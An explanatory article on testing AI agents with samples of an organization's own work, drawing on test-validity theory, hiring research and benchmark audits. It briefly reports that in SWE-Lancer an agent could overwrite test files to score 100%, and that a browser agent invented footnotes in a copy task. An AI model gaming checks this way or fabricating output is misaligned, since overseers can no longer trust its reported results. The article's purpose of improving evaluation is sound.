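# Testing AI agents on samples of real work before delegating to them

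## What it means to test an agent on a sample of its work

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a database, a web browser or an email account. A language model chooses each step. Organizations use agents to answer customers, write software and do other office work that employees used to do. Before an organization hands over such work, it can give the agent a sample of cases from it and mark the results. Employers have long tested job applicants in the same way, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes these work-sample tests as among the more valid predictors of job performance.

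A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions and turns its output into actions. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out. This matters to buyers because much of the published evidence is about models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared how reliably tests rank complete systems with how reliably they rank the models inside them. On a scale where 1 means that measurement error plays no part in the ranking, fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored 0.94 to 0.99, while models alone scored 0.148 to 0.841. A model's reported success is therefore rather weak evidence about a product that uses the same model in a different scaffold.

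A task is one piece of work, with its inputs and a standard for judging the result. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Two runs of the same task can end differently, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested a coding agent on four scientific tasks under many configurations. In 42% of the configurations, repeating the run changed whether the agent finished.

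A work sample for an agent is a set of tasks taken from the work to be delegated or closely modeled on it. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, usually public, for comparing many AI systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists the parts of a classic benchmark: a defined problem, a shared dataset with a portion held back for evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. A benchmark's tasks need not resemble the work a particular company wants to delegate, such as answering its email.

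The buyer of an agent usually sees a demonstration on cases the vendor chose and benchmark scores on tasks that third parties chose. The buyer also has a record of its own past cases and staff who can recognize a good answer to them, which the vendor mostly lacks. Relying only on the vendor's evidence can mislead the buyer. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes how sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, based on how they had built the tools. An independent evaluation later found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

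### The job interview

In November 2025, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, argued for testing AI on one's own work in *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing. He bases the argument partly on problems with benchmarks. Many publish their questions and answers, which then end up in the training data of the models being tested. Even without such leaks, it can be hard to tell what a score measures. For example, MMLU-Pro, a popular benchmark, asks for the mean cranial capacity of *Homo erectus* and offers ten possible answers. It is also unknown whether a rise from 84% to 85% is as large an achievement as one from 40% to 41%. Mollick grants that benchmarks taken together do seem to track some underlying ability. But the robust ones concentrate on mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, so a company that wants business advice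 or good prose will find few that help.

The other part is an analogy with hiring. Companies spend heavily to find people who are better than average at their jobs, and take special care over anyone who will advise many others. An AI system that will handle thousands of tasks deserves similar care, and in Mollick's view a "good enough" result on a public test falls well short of that standard. The essay proposes that organizations write realistic scenarios from their own use, run each one several times, give experts time to assess the results, and compare models on the same tasks. They should expect to do this several times a year, as new models appear. The essay's best example so far is GDPval, OpenAI's test on realistic projects that experienced professionals devised.

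Mollick also tried a small interview of this kind. He asked several models to rate the viability of a company that would deliver guacamole by drone, on a scale from 1 to 10, and had each model do so ten times. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed widely between models. Mollick would have given the idea a 2 or less, and most of the models rated it higher. A gap of three or four points, repeated across every proposal a company puts to its system, would consistently bias the company's decisions in one direction.

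The interview analogy holds only up to a point. An agent is in some ways easier to interview than a person, since it can attempt the same task ten times without remembering the earlier attempts, provided the tester clears its memory. But an agent's success on a difficult case may not mean it can manage the easy ones. An interviewer would assume this of a human candidate, and Mollick's own remark that AI has strange abilities and weaknesses is a reason to distrust the assumption with agents. The stakes also differ because, as Reynolds notes, an organization can copy one AI component across a large volume of work, so a single flaw becomes a repeated, correlated failure. The essay gives no rule for the hardest part, which is deciding how many scenarios are enough and what result should count as a pass. Because the drone question has no agreed answer, the ratings show a model's leanings but don't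 provide a failure rate, the share of tasks whose result does not meet the standard.

### An agent for invoice queries

A hypothetical firm receives 12,000 invoice queries a year from its suppliers, and a team in the accounts department answers them by email. The firm is thinking of buying an agent that would read each query, look up the relevant records and write the reply.

| Type of query | Share | Queries a year | What a good answer takes |
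|---|---|---|---|
| Price or status check | 50% | 6,000 | Finding the invoice and reporting the amount or the payment date |
| Missing purchase order | 25% | 3,000 | Tracing the order behind the invoice, or asking the right colleague |
| Duplicate or credit note | 15% | 1,800 | Working out which documents overlap and what the firm still owes |
| Contract dispute | 8% | 960 | Comparing the invoice with the contract and setting out the disagreement |
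| Change of bank details | 2% | 240 | Confirming the request through a separate channel before anyone alters the record |

Half of the work is close to a lookup. The smallest category is also the most dangerous, because a fraudster who poses as a supplier and gives a new account number can divert every later payment. An error there could be serious enough to fail the agent, whatever its other marks.

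Suppose the firm gives the agent some of last year's queries and the replies look good. To conclude that it can hand the work over, the firm needs several more steps of reasoning, which specialists in educational testing have spent decades identifying.

### From a mark to a decision

The standard account comes from Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). Kane argues that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of the scores, not to the test itself. One validates that interpretation or use by checking the inferences that lead from what the test-taker did to what the tester wants to conclude. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a primer for medical educators, explains the four inferences. Scoring goes from a performance to a mark. Generalization goes from the marks on these tasks to performance on similar tasks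 in the same test setting. Extrapolation goes from performance in the test setting to performance in real work, and the decision inference goes from performance in real work to an action. The accounts department would be assuming that its markers judged the replies correctly, that other queries of the same kinds would have produced similar marks, that the agent will do as well on live queries, and that such performance is reason enough to delegate.

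Scoring fails when the mark does not capture what mattered. An agent might send a supplier a courteous, well-organized email saying that the firm has applied a credit note, while the ledger remains unchanged. A marker who sees only the email will pass it. Anthropic makes the same distinction for a flight-booking agent, whose final message may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Scoring can also mark good work as a failure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a benchmark task when it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

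A score can also accurately measure the wrong thing. Reynolds imagines a law firm whose lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in an AI system's drafts. If the system also leaves out a controlling case in 20% of its memos, and nobody checks for omissions, a fifth of the finished memos are defective despite the 99% catch rate. Adding more tasks to the test would make the estimate of that rate more precise, but it still wouldn't detect the omissions.

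Even if the marking is fair, the choice of tasks can mislead the firm about how well the agent's performance will generalize. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which a score on a set of test cases stands for performance on further cases of the same sort. The test cases must be independent of the system, they must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. The accounts department could violate all three without noticing. It might test the agent on queries it had already sent to the vendor for fine-tuning. A clerk might pick out tidy queries with complete paperwork, a dozen of them from the same supplier. Even a random draw of 50 queries would contain, on average, only one request to change bank details, which is too few to judge how the agent handles them.

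An agent's success on a sample of tasks may not generalize to the rest of its work. Peh and colleagues report that in performance assessments of people, success on one task only weakly predicts success on another. If an agent's results don't generalize either, its score depends largely on which queries the firm happened to choose. Its results also vary between runs of the same task. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on three runs out of four will succeed on three runs in a row only about 42% of the time, so a single good run of each task is weak evidence of consistency.

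Extrapolation is the inference from an agent's performance on the test to its performance in real work. Cook and Hatala observe that examiners who use medical simulators rarely care how trainees perform in the simulation itself; they care how trainees would perform in real life. The firm's test might use queries with every attachment in place and a copy of the ledger that never changes, whereas live queries arrive with missing attachments, suppliers write back to argue, and colleagues correct records while the agent is reading them.

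Small differences between samples can change how well a model scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a famous benchmark of labelled photographs, by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking stayed the same. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had gathered the data. A test may therefore identify the better of two agents correctly but understate the failure rate of both, which matters to a buyer deciding whether to delegate at all.

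Using its own cases makes this step much shorter for the firm. Reynolds uses the term "replacement" for substituting direct evidence from the workplace for the long argument from a benchmark score to a general ability and then to the job. The local result does not validate the benchmark, and it applies only to the cases and setup that produced it. In a hypothetical example, Reynolds has a law firm test one AI application on 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods. After lawyers review the memos, 1 of the 200 on termination clauses still contains a substantive defect, compared with 18 of the 200 on notice periods. Grouping both kinds of request under "employment law" would have hidden this difference, and the label "invoice queries" could hide similar ones.

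Even where all of this holds, the decision can be wrong. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. It is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and because treating the cancers it finds often does not improve the outcome. In the accounts department, suppose the agent's true failure rate is 2%, or 240 queries a year. If the failures all fall among the 6,000 price and status checks, some suppliers will receive a wrong date and write again. If they are the 240 requests to change bank details, the agent mishandles every one, including any that a fraudster sent. The failure rate is the same in both cases, but it could support handing over the whole inbox only in the first. The firm also has to compare the agent with its own staff, who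 make mistakes too, and account for the time spent checking the agent's replies. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide to Kane's framework, ranks this inference, from test results to a decision, as the most important of the four.

Kane wrote that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link," and the few attempts to apply the scheme to AI have found weak links in different places. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) built a capability scale from benchmark scores and audited it. Extrapolation passed because the scale tracked two outside criteria, but scoring failed and generalization was not established. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating the maturity of agents, offers evidence for parts of scoring and generalization but none yet for the inferences a buyer would rely on most. Cook and Hatala advise testers to write down their assumptions beforehand,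 rank them by how doubtful they are, and collect evidence on the most doubtful first. For the invoice firm, that probably means starting with whether its markers check the ledger as well as the email, and with the 240 bank-detail requests, few of which a casual sample would include.

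## What hiring research found about work samples

Since the first decade of the twentieth century, psychologists have studied how well hiring tests predict job performance. They have measured this relationship for people, but the invoice firm would have to trust that an agent that does well on a test will also do well in real work.

In 1968 the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell distinguished two ways of testing job applicants. An employer can treat a test result as a sign of some trait that seems to matter for the job, such as intelligence or conscientiousness, or can have the applicant do a sample of the job itself. If the invoice firm were hiring a clerk, a test of numerical reasoning would provide a sign, and ten of last year's queries would provide a sample. For the buyer of an invoice agent, a benchmark score in mathematics or science is mostly a sign. Wernimont and Campbell complained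 that psychologists had come to use tests "as signs, or indicators of predispositions to behave in certain ways" (quoted in Smith 1991, *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*, a review for the US National Research Council). They assumed that past performance is the best predictor of future performance, so they wanted employers to search an applicant's work history for examples of the behavior the job requires, and to set a work sample or simulation if they found none.

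Smith collects several reasons why work samples might predict well. Complex work may draw on abilities that interact, which an employer misses by testing each ability separately and adding up the scores. A sample also shows a person's working habits. Or it may select people who have done similar work before, who don't necessarily have the most aptitude.

Tests that closely resemble the job have not always tracked performance on it, though. In one study that Smith describes, maintenance mechanics at a food company installed pulleys, repaired a gearbox and did two other tasks from their trade. Their scores correlated with supervisors' ratings of their tool use, accuracy and general mechanical ability, while none of the paper-and-pencil tests correlated significantly with those ratings. In another study, sewing-machine operators took three tests that closely copied shirt-making operations, but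 their scores were almost unrelated to their piece-rate earnings. Smith suggests that earnings may have been a poor measure of performance, but the researcher who ran the study offered no explanation.

### The validity coefficient and its two corrections

A validity coefficient is the correlation between people's test scores and a measure of their job performance, which psychologists call the criterion. It is 0 if the scores have no linear relation to performance and 1 if performance rises in exact proportion to them. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better performer about 61% of the time when the coefficient is 0.33 and about 68% of the time when it is 0.54, compared with 50% for a choice made by coin toss.

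The correlation that researchers observe between test scores and job performance usually understates the one an employer wants to know. One reason is that performance is normally measured by a supervisor's rating, and two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree. Analysts typically put the reliability of such ratings, meaning the correlation between two raters, at 0.52 or 0.60. To correct for the disagreement, they divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. Assuming a lower reliability therefore gives a higher corrected correlation. An observed 0.26 becomes 0.34 if the reliability is 0.60, and 0.36 if it is 0.52.

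The other reason is range restriction. An employer wants to know how well a test sorts applicants, but can only observe the performance of the people it hired. If it hired them for their high test scores, their scores will be fairly similar, and the correlation with performance will shrink. Analysts correct for this using the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. If a firm hires the top-scoring half of its applicants based on the test alone, the standard deviation of its employees' scores will be only 0.60 times that of its applicants' scores. The ratio is then 1.67, and the correction can raise the correlation by up to 67%.

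### From 0.54 to 0.33

*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), for years the standard reference, summarized 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. Work samples ranked first with a validity of 0.54, slightly ahead of general mental ability tests at 0.51. Schmidt and Hunter took the 0.54 from a 1984 analysis that did not list the studies behind it. Later researchers traced the figure to a 1974 narrative review, which predates modern meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of results from many studies.

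The estimate fell when Roth, Bobko and McFarland went back to the original research for *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (2005). They counted a test as a work sample only if the person performed tasks physically or psychologically similar to those of the job. The 1974 review had also counted written tests of job knowledge and tests that ask how someone would handle a situation. Some of its studies had compared only the best and worst thirds of a group, which inflates a correlation. In others, the people who judged job performance already knew the test scores or had given the test themselves. Roth and colleagues pooled six results with this last fault and found an average correlation of 0.69.

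After they excluded such data, 54 studies of more than 10,000 people remained. The average observed correlation was 0.26, which rose to 0.33 after correction for unreliable performance measures. The corrected correlation was 0.40 in studies published up to 1982 and 0.31 in later ones. Correlations differed little between supervisors' ratings and objective measures such as output.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) adopted the 0.33 when they revised the whole 1998 list in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. They added a standard deviation of 0.09 for how much the true validity of work samples varies between settings. From this they calculated a lower 80% credibility value of 0.21, which about nine settings in ten should exceed. An employer can therefore expect a work sample to have some value in almost any setting, but can't count on it reaching the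 average of 0.33.

The same revision is best known for criticizing corrections for range restriction. Those corrections don't explain why the work-sample figure fell, since Schmidt and Hunter had noted that they could not make one for work samples, though they had made one for many of the alternatives. If those other estimates had been left unchanged, work samples at 0.33 would have looked much worse than tests of mental ability at 0.51.

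### Why the older corrections were too large

The estimate for mental ability shows the problem most clearly. It came from studies of a US government test battery, in which the average observed correlation for jobs of medium complexity was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. The range restriction correction accounts for almost two-thirds of the total increase, so it needs to be accurate.

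To make that correction, researchers must know how widely scores vary among applicants. They can usually learn this only from predictive studies, which test applicants and measure their performance later. Most studies are concurrent, which means they test people who already have the job. Concurrent studies made up about 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses that Sackett and colleagues examined, and 53 of the 54 on work samples.

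In a concurrent study, the employees were hired by some method other than the test under study, perhaps an interview. This narrows the spread of their test scores only to the extent that interview performance correlates with test scores. Sackett and colleagues calculated the size of this effect. If the original method correlates 0.50 with the test and the employer hires half of its applicants, the standard deviation of test scores falls from 1 to 0.92. Selecting on the test itself at the same hiring rate would have cut it to 0.60. A correlation of 0.50 is about the highest they could find between two different kinds of selection method, and random error in the test weakens the effect further. The right correction for this narrowing in a typical concurrent study is therefore between nothing and about 10%.

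Meta-analysts had nevertheless applied the large correction from the few predictive studies to all studies. One European analysis of mental ability tests found 120 studies but had a ratio for only 20. It applied the average of those ratios, 1.61, to all 120. This helped raise its estimate from an observed 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies were concurrent.

More than half of the ratios in the European analysis were inferred from hiring rates, not measured, on the assumption that employers had chosen people by the test alone. Sackett and colleagues checked this method against admissions data from 174 American colleges. The colleges' average offer rate of 62% would imply a ratio of 1.54 for scores on the SAT admissions test, but the actual ratio was 1.2. An analysis of interviews assumed, without evidence, that employers in the concurrent studies had originally hired only 5% of applicants.

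The government test battery had a different fault. No employer in those studies had used the scores to hire anyone, and there were no applicant data. The analyst therefore pooled employees from many jobs to stand in for the applicants to each one, which gave a ratio of 1.5. According to Sackett and colleagues, employers could have produced a ratio that large only by hiring very selectively on something that correlated at least 0.80 with the test. A later set of 264 similar studies gave a ratio of 1.06.

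Sackett and colleagues did not correct for range restriction when they had no trustworthy ratio, because they preferred a slight underestimate to a large overestimate. Their estimate for mental ability, which combines the American studies with European and British ones, is 0.31.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Standard deviation | Lower 80% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same planned questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
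| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Background questionnaire with data-based scoring | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

The top four methods all concern a particular job. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, but it varies so much between settings that a cautious employer might prefer a work sample, whose validity is slightly higher at the low end of its range. On these figures, work samples have only a small advantage over cognitive tests, at 0.33 against 0.31. The advantage grew when a newer analysis of 113 studies from the twenty-first century put cognitive tests at only 0.23. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that result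 and mentions a proposed explanation, that jobs now depend more on teamwork and less on the manufacturing tasks that dominated the older studies.

Berry, Lievens and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, reported supporting evidence in *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*. They examined combinations of six selection methods and found that leaving out tests of general mental ability generally reduced validity little or not at all. Work samples were not among the six, so this weakens the claim that these tests are indispensable but doesn't show that work samples should replace them.

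### Objections to the revision

One reviewer of the 2022 article began by asking, "Why didn't you publish this 40 years ago". The main published criticism that Sackett and colleagues discuss comes from Oh, Le and Roth. Roth also led the 2005 analysis of work samples. As Sackett and colleagues describe it, the criticism is that range restriction can sometimes matter in concurrent studies too. They agree, but reply that the test would have to correlate above 0.70 with whatever the employer originally used to hire, and the employer would have to have hired no more than about a tenth of its applicants. This could happen when a firm replaces one vendor's test with a similar one from another vendor, but they consider it implausible for the average study.

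The dispute makes little practical difference for work samples. When Sackett and colleagues recalculated their estimates using the highest average range restriction they thought plausible, the estimate for work samples rose only from 0.33 to 0.36.

Hough and Oswald, in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, accept the correction but question whether it is useful to rank selection methods at all. They argue that validity depends largely on how well what an employer tests matches what it wants to predict. In medical education, for example, a test of judgment in dealing with people predicted students' performance at schools oriented toward patient care, but not at schools oriented toward basic science. By this argument, structured interviews would have a high average validity partly because their designers usually start by analyzing the job. Work samples would not be inherently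 better predictors either, and one that covered the wrong part of the job would lose much of its advantage.

A comparison in the 2022 article gives a reason to doubt rankings of hiring methods. In separate meta-analyses, cognitive tests predicted job performance better than assessment centers, in which candidates for management work through simulated tasks (0.51 versus 0.37). When researchers looked only at studies that gave both to the same people and used the same measure of performance, assessment centers predicted it better (0.44 versus 0.22). The separate analyses had counted different things as job performance.

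The evidence also has a gap that better statistics can't close, because only one of the 54 studies tested applicants. The others tested employees who had already learned the job and who may have tried less hard because nothing depended on the result. So the 0.33 mostly describes how well work sample scores agree with experienced employees' current performance. Roth and colleagues could not compare this with how well the scores predict new hires' performance.

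### What the coefficient is worth to an employer

Schmidt and Hunter give a formula for the benefit of a selection method compared with hiring at random. The average gain per person hired is the validity coefficient times the standard deviation of job performance times the average test score of those hired, measured in standard deviations above the applicant average.

Suppose the invoice firm has five applicants for one clerk's job and hires whoever scores highest on a work sample. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of five scores will average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. At the old validity of 0.54, the expected gain in performance is 1.163 × 0.54, or about 0.63 standard deviations. At 0.33, it is about 0.38. In a setting where the validity is 0.21, the lower credibility value, it would be 0.24.

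Schmidt and Hunter report that the standard deviation of output in skilled jobs is about 32% of average output. If the clerk's job is typical of skilled work, the firm could expect the top scorer to produce about 20% more than a clerk chosen at random under the old estimate, and about 12% more under the new one. Even the smaller gain is useful for a short test, especially if the clerk stays for several years. But these figures are averages over many such decisions, and in any one decision the top scorer may be a poor clerk.

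### From applicants to agents

Some of this evidence favors using work samples for agents. Tests built around a particular job tend to predict performance in it better than general tests do. Hough and Oswald attribute this to the match between test and job, an explanation that doesn't obviously depend on the candidate being human. An invoice firm can get a much closer match by testing an agent on the firm's own queries than by using a public benchmark.

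Some of the usual drawbacks of work samples also matter less with agents. Schmidt and Hunter point out that work samples cost much more than mental ability tests and suit only applicants who already know the job. A human applicant can spare only a few hours, gets tired and may try harder than usual because someone is watching. An agent can answer hundreds of old queries, more than once if necessary, usually at little cost apart from the marking. The firm also expects the agent to do the work from the first day, and Sackett and colleagues recommend work samples for people in that situation.

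The firm may also have a better measure of job performance than personnel researchers, who mostly have to rely on a supervisor's overall impression of a year's work. The accounts department could check an agent's live replies one at a time against the ledger and compare the test results with a count of actual failures. It would have to keep the two judgments separate, since a clerk who remembers that the agent did well on the test may be lenient with its live replies. The older work-sample research that produced the correlation of 0.69 had this fault. Smith reports a related warning from a 1982 review, in which some work samples correlated as high as 0.75 with performance in an assessment center. The reviewers cautioned that comparing one job-like test with another may measure the consistency of testing more than the prediction of real work. The same objection would apply to a high correlation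 between an agent's results on two sets of archived queries.

These figures may not apply to AI agents, because a validity coefficient describes differences among people who share many basic abilities. Anyone who applies to be an invoice clerk can presumably remember a supplier's message for a few minutes and will notice if a reply is addressed to the wrong company. The employer doesn't have to test these abilities, so a few queries can reveal how applicants differ in their other skills. The firm can't assume that an agent has the same basic abilities. An agent might compare a contract with an invoice more accurately than the staff do and then send the answer to the wrong supplier.

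Work samples probably predict people's performance partly because they reflect general ability. Roth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between work-sample scores and tests of general cognitive ability, and military studies that corrected for range restriction suggested it could be as high as 0.48. An applicant who does well on some queries may therefore be quick to learn the others. An agent's strengths are more uneven, so the firm has less reason to expect an agent that handles contract disputes well to also handle a change of bank details safely.

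A more basic problem is that a correlation only describes how candidates compare with one another. Suppose five agents would fail on 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of the firm's 12,000 queries a year, and their test scores correlate strongly with those rates. If five worse agents had the same scores but each failed 20 percentage points more often, the correlation would be exactly the same, because adding a constant to every failure rate does not affect it. Yet the best agent in the first group would mishandle 240 queries a year, and the best in the second 2,640. A firm that must fill a clerk's job may be content to hire the best applicant, but one that can leave the work with its present staff needs to know whether even the best agent is good enough.

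The coefficient also depends on how much the candidates differ. If a firm has shortlisted five agents that use similar models and fail about equally often, their test scores may hardly correlate with their later performance, because most of the remaining differences are due to chance. The same test could still give a good estimate of their shared failure rate, which is more useful than the ranking for deciding whether to delegate.

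This literature contains no comparable validity coefficient for AI agents. The figures in Schmidt and Hunter and in Sackett and colleagues all come from people. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) reviewed 40 works on AI systems that help recruit people, a neighboring subject, and judged that the works had no common effect size to pool. They also warned that an agent's success at a recruiting task does not show that it selects suitable employees. *The Price of Intelligence* compared its outside criteria with a scale of general capability, not with results on a sample of one organization's work.

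Researchers could estimate the correlation between work sample results and later failures by giving many agents the same work sample, putting them all on the same live work and counting their failures. A single buyer could not do this usefully, because with five agents and a true correlation of 0.33, the standard error would be roughly 0.45, larger than the correlation itself. Personnel psychologists had a milder form of this problem. Their studies usually had 40 to 70 employees each, and the results differed so much that from the 1930s to the 1970s the prevailing belief was that a test's validity really changed between apparently identical jobs. According to Schmidt and Hunter, most of those differences were statistical artifacts, and small samples were the largest source.

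## What benchmark scores and vendor claims leave out

A company choosing an agent has no validity coefficient to rely on, but it can consult the benchmark scores that vendors publish with each new model and the rankings that independent testing firms publish. These figures are free and somewhat informative. How informative they are depends on how the benchmark's makers chose and graded the tasks, and on how closely their setup resembles the buyer's.

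### Faulty tasks and lenient graders

Some scores are wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checked ten popular agent benchmarks against a list of good practices drawn from earlier reports of faults and the team's own work. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, the requirement that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, the requirement that a passing grade shows the agent completed the task. All ten had gaps in their published reporting.

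Later writers sometimes merge the two counts. For example, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports seven benchmarks with one kind of flaw or the other. The original figures imply that at least four benchmarks had both kinds and that between seven and ten had at least one.

On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing outscored one built on GPT-4o, 38% to 35%. About 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. A competent agent should look up the rules and refuse, but the grader checked only that the database had not changed, so the agent that did nothing passed all of these tasks. The invoice firm could easily make the same mistake. If its test counts a fraudulent request to change bank details as handled correctly whenever the supplier's record stays the same, an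 agent that ignores all such emails will get full marks.

The usual fault in software benchmarks was inadequate testing. KernelBench, which tests agents on writing code for graphics chips, varied the input values but not the shape or layout of the data, and overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. Faults can also make agents look worse than they are. Websites had changed since OSWorld's tasks were written, which broke 13 of the 46 browser problems and lowered one agent's score on them by 28 points. A buyer therefore can't correct for faulty benchmarks by subtracting a few points from every score.

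These counts describe benchmarks as of mid-2025, and some newer ones have adopted the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, isolated its agents from the held-out test data after a pilot study exposed shortcuts, but it still lacked a baseline from human researchers.

Many agent benchmarks also use a language model to play the customer. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an experiment on τ-bench's retail tasks that measured differences of up to 9 percentage points in agents' success rates depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people, the simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Caban also argues that the losses from poor tasks, unrealistic customers and unreliable grading multiply. For example, if 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal is preserved at the three stages,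 only 42% is left. These percentages are hypothetical, and Caban could not put a number on the grading stage for any benchmark examined.

### Public answers, chosen tasks and other scaffolds

A sound benchmark can still mislead once its questions are public. Mollick worried that the answers end up in training data. Developers can also tune an agent to a public test without seeing the answers, by keeping whatever changes raise the score. Testing the same systems on hidden tasks can reveal either problem. A competition for industrial maintenance agents, which drew 149 teams, did this. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the competition's planning track, the average hidden score was 11.3 points below the public one. Tuning could explain the drop, but the hidden tasks could also have been harder.

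The choice of tasks affects a benchmark score even when nobody has seen the tasks beforehand. Ndzomga calls benchmark tasks "a convenience sample", meaning that their makers do not draw them at random from all the work agents might do, or from any one buyer's work. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of price checks and 20% of contract disputes. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it would fail 10.5% of the time. The invoice firm receives 6,000 price checks and 960 disputes a year, so the agent would fail on about 3.6% of those queries. Both figures are accurate, but the firm could not calculate its own from the benchmark's without knowing the failure rate for each type.

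A score also depends on the scaffold and settings used to produce it, and a vendor will naturally publish the score from the setup that works best. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found in *GDPval* that more than half of the PDF files GPT-5 made contained stray black squares. Prompting the model to check its files before handing them over eliminated the squares and raised the share of comparisons it won by 5 percentage points.

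### GDPval

GDPval, which Mollick singled out for praise, is OpenAI's attempt to build a benchmark from real office work. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. From each sector they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, for 44 in all. These include accountants, customer service representatives and purchasing agents, so several would look relevant to the invoice firm.

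Professionals from each occupation wrote the tasks. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work, such as a report or spreadsheet, based on something the professional had produced. At least three people reviewed each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation.

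Experts from the same occupation graded the public tasks. They saw the request and a set of unlabeled deliverables, one from a person and the others from AI, and ranked them. Each comparison took more than an hour. Every model attempted each task three times, and three experts judged each attempt. The blinding was imperfect because a grader might recognize a model by its style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Experts agreed with one another in 71% of cases, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them in 66%.

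| Published | Model | Wins or ties against the human professional |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.8% |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. Within seven months, OpenAI's models went from losing most of these comparisons to winning or tying more than four in five. GPT-5's figure comes from CoinGeek. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses the December score, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reports the April scores.

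The last row doesn't imply a failure rate of about 15%, because an expert who prefers the human's report may still find the AI's usable, and two deliverables can tie because both are poor. Preferences also don't show how bad the worst failures are. Stricter marking can produce far lower figures. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing firm, reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra led its test of reasoning over professional documents but satisfied every criterion on only 31% of attempts.

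The tasks also leave out much of what makes office work difficult. Patwardhan and colleagues supply all the context in the request, and note that performance falls when they supply less. They exclude work that depends on talking to other people, proprietary software, personal data or extensive unwritten knowledge. That would rule out a good part of the invoice firm's work. GDPval's tasks for accountants could test whether an agent writes a good reconciliation report, but not whether it phones a supplier to confirm a new account number.

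### Three tasks from one person's job

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, argues that benchmarks favor clean, closed tasks because those are easy to mark automatically. It points out that models had matched professionals on the GDPval benchmark while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher therefore picked three tasks that staff had really done, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an agent to do each one, and asked whether the result was good enough to use.

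Claude Code built a working web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters, but some features were missing and many of its predictions differed widely from those of the original. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that a researcher supplied. After two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all, the article still contained so many small errors that the researcher would rather have started again. The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. Claude's browser extension struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas moved the main text to one site but invented the footnotes. At one point, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the draft to more than ten thousand subscribers.

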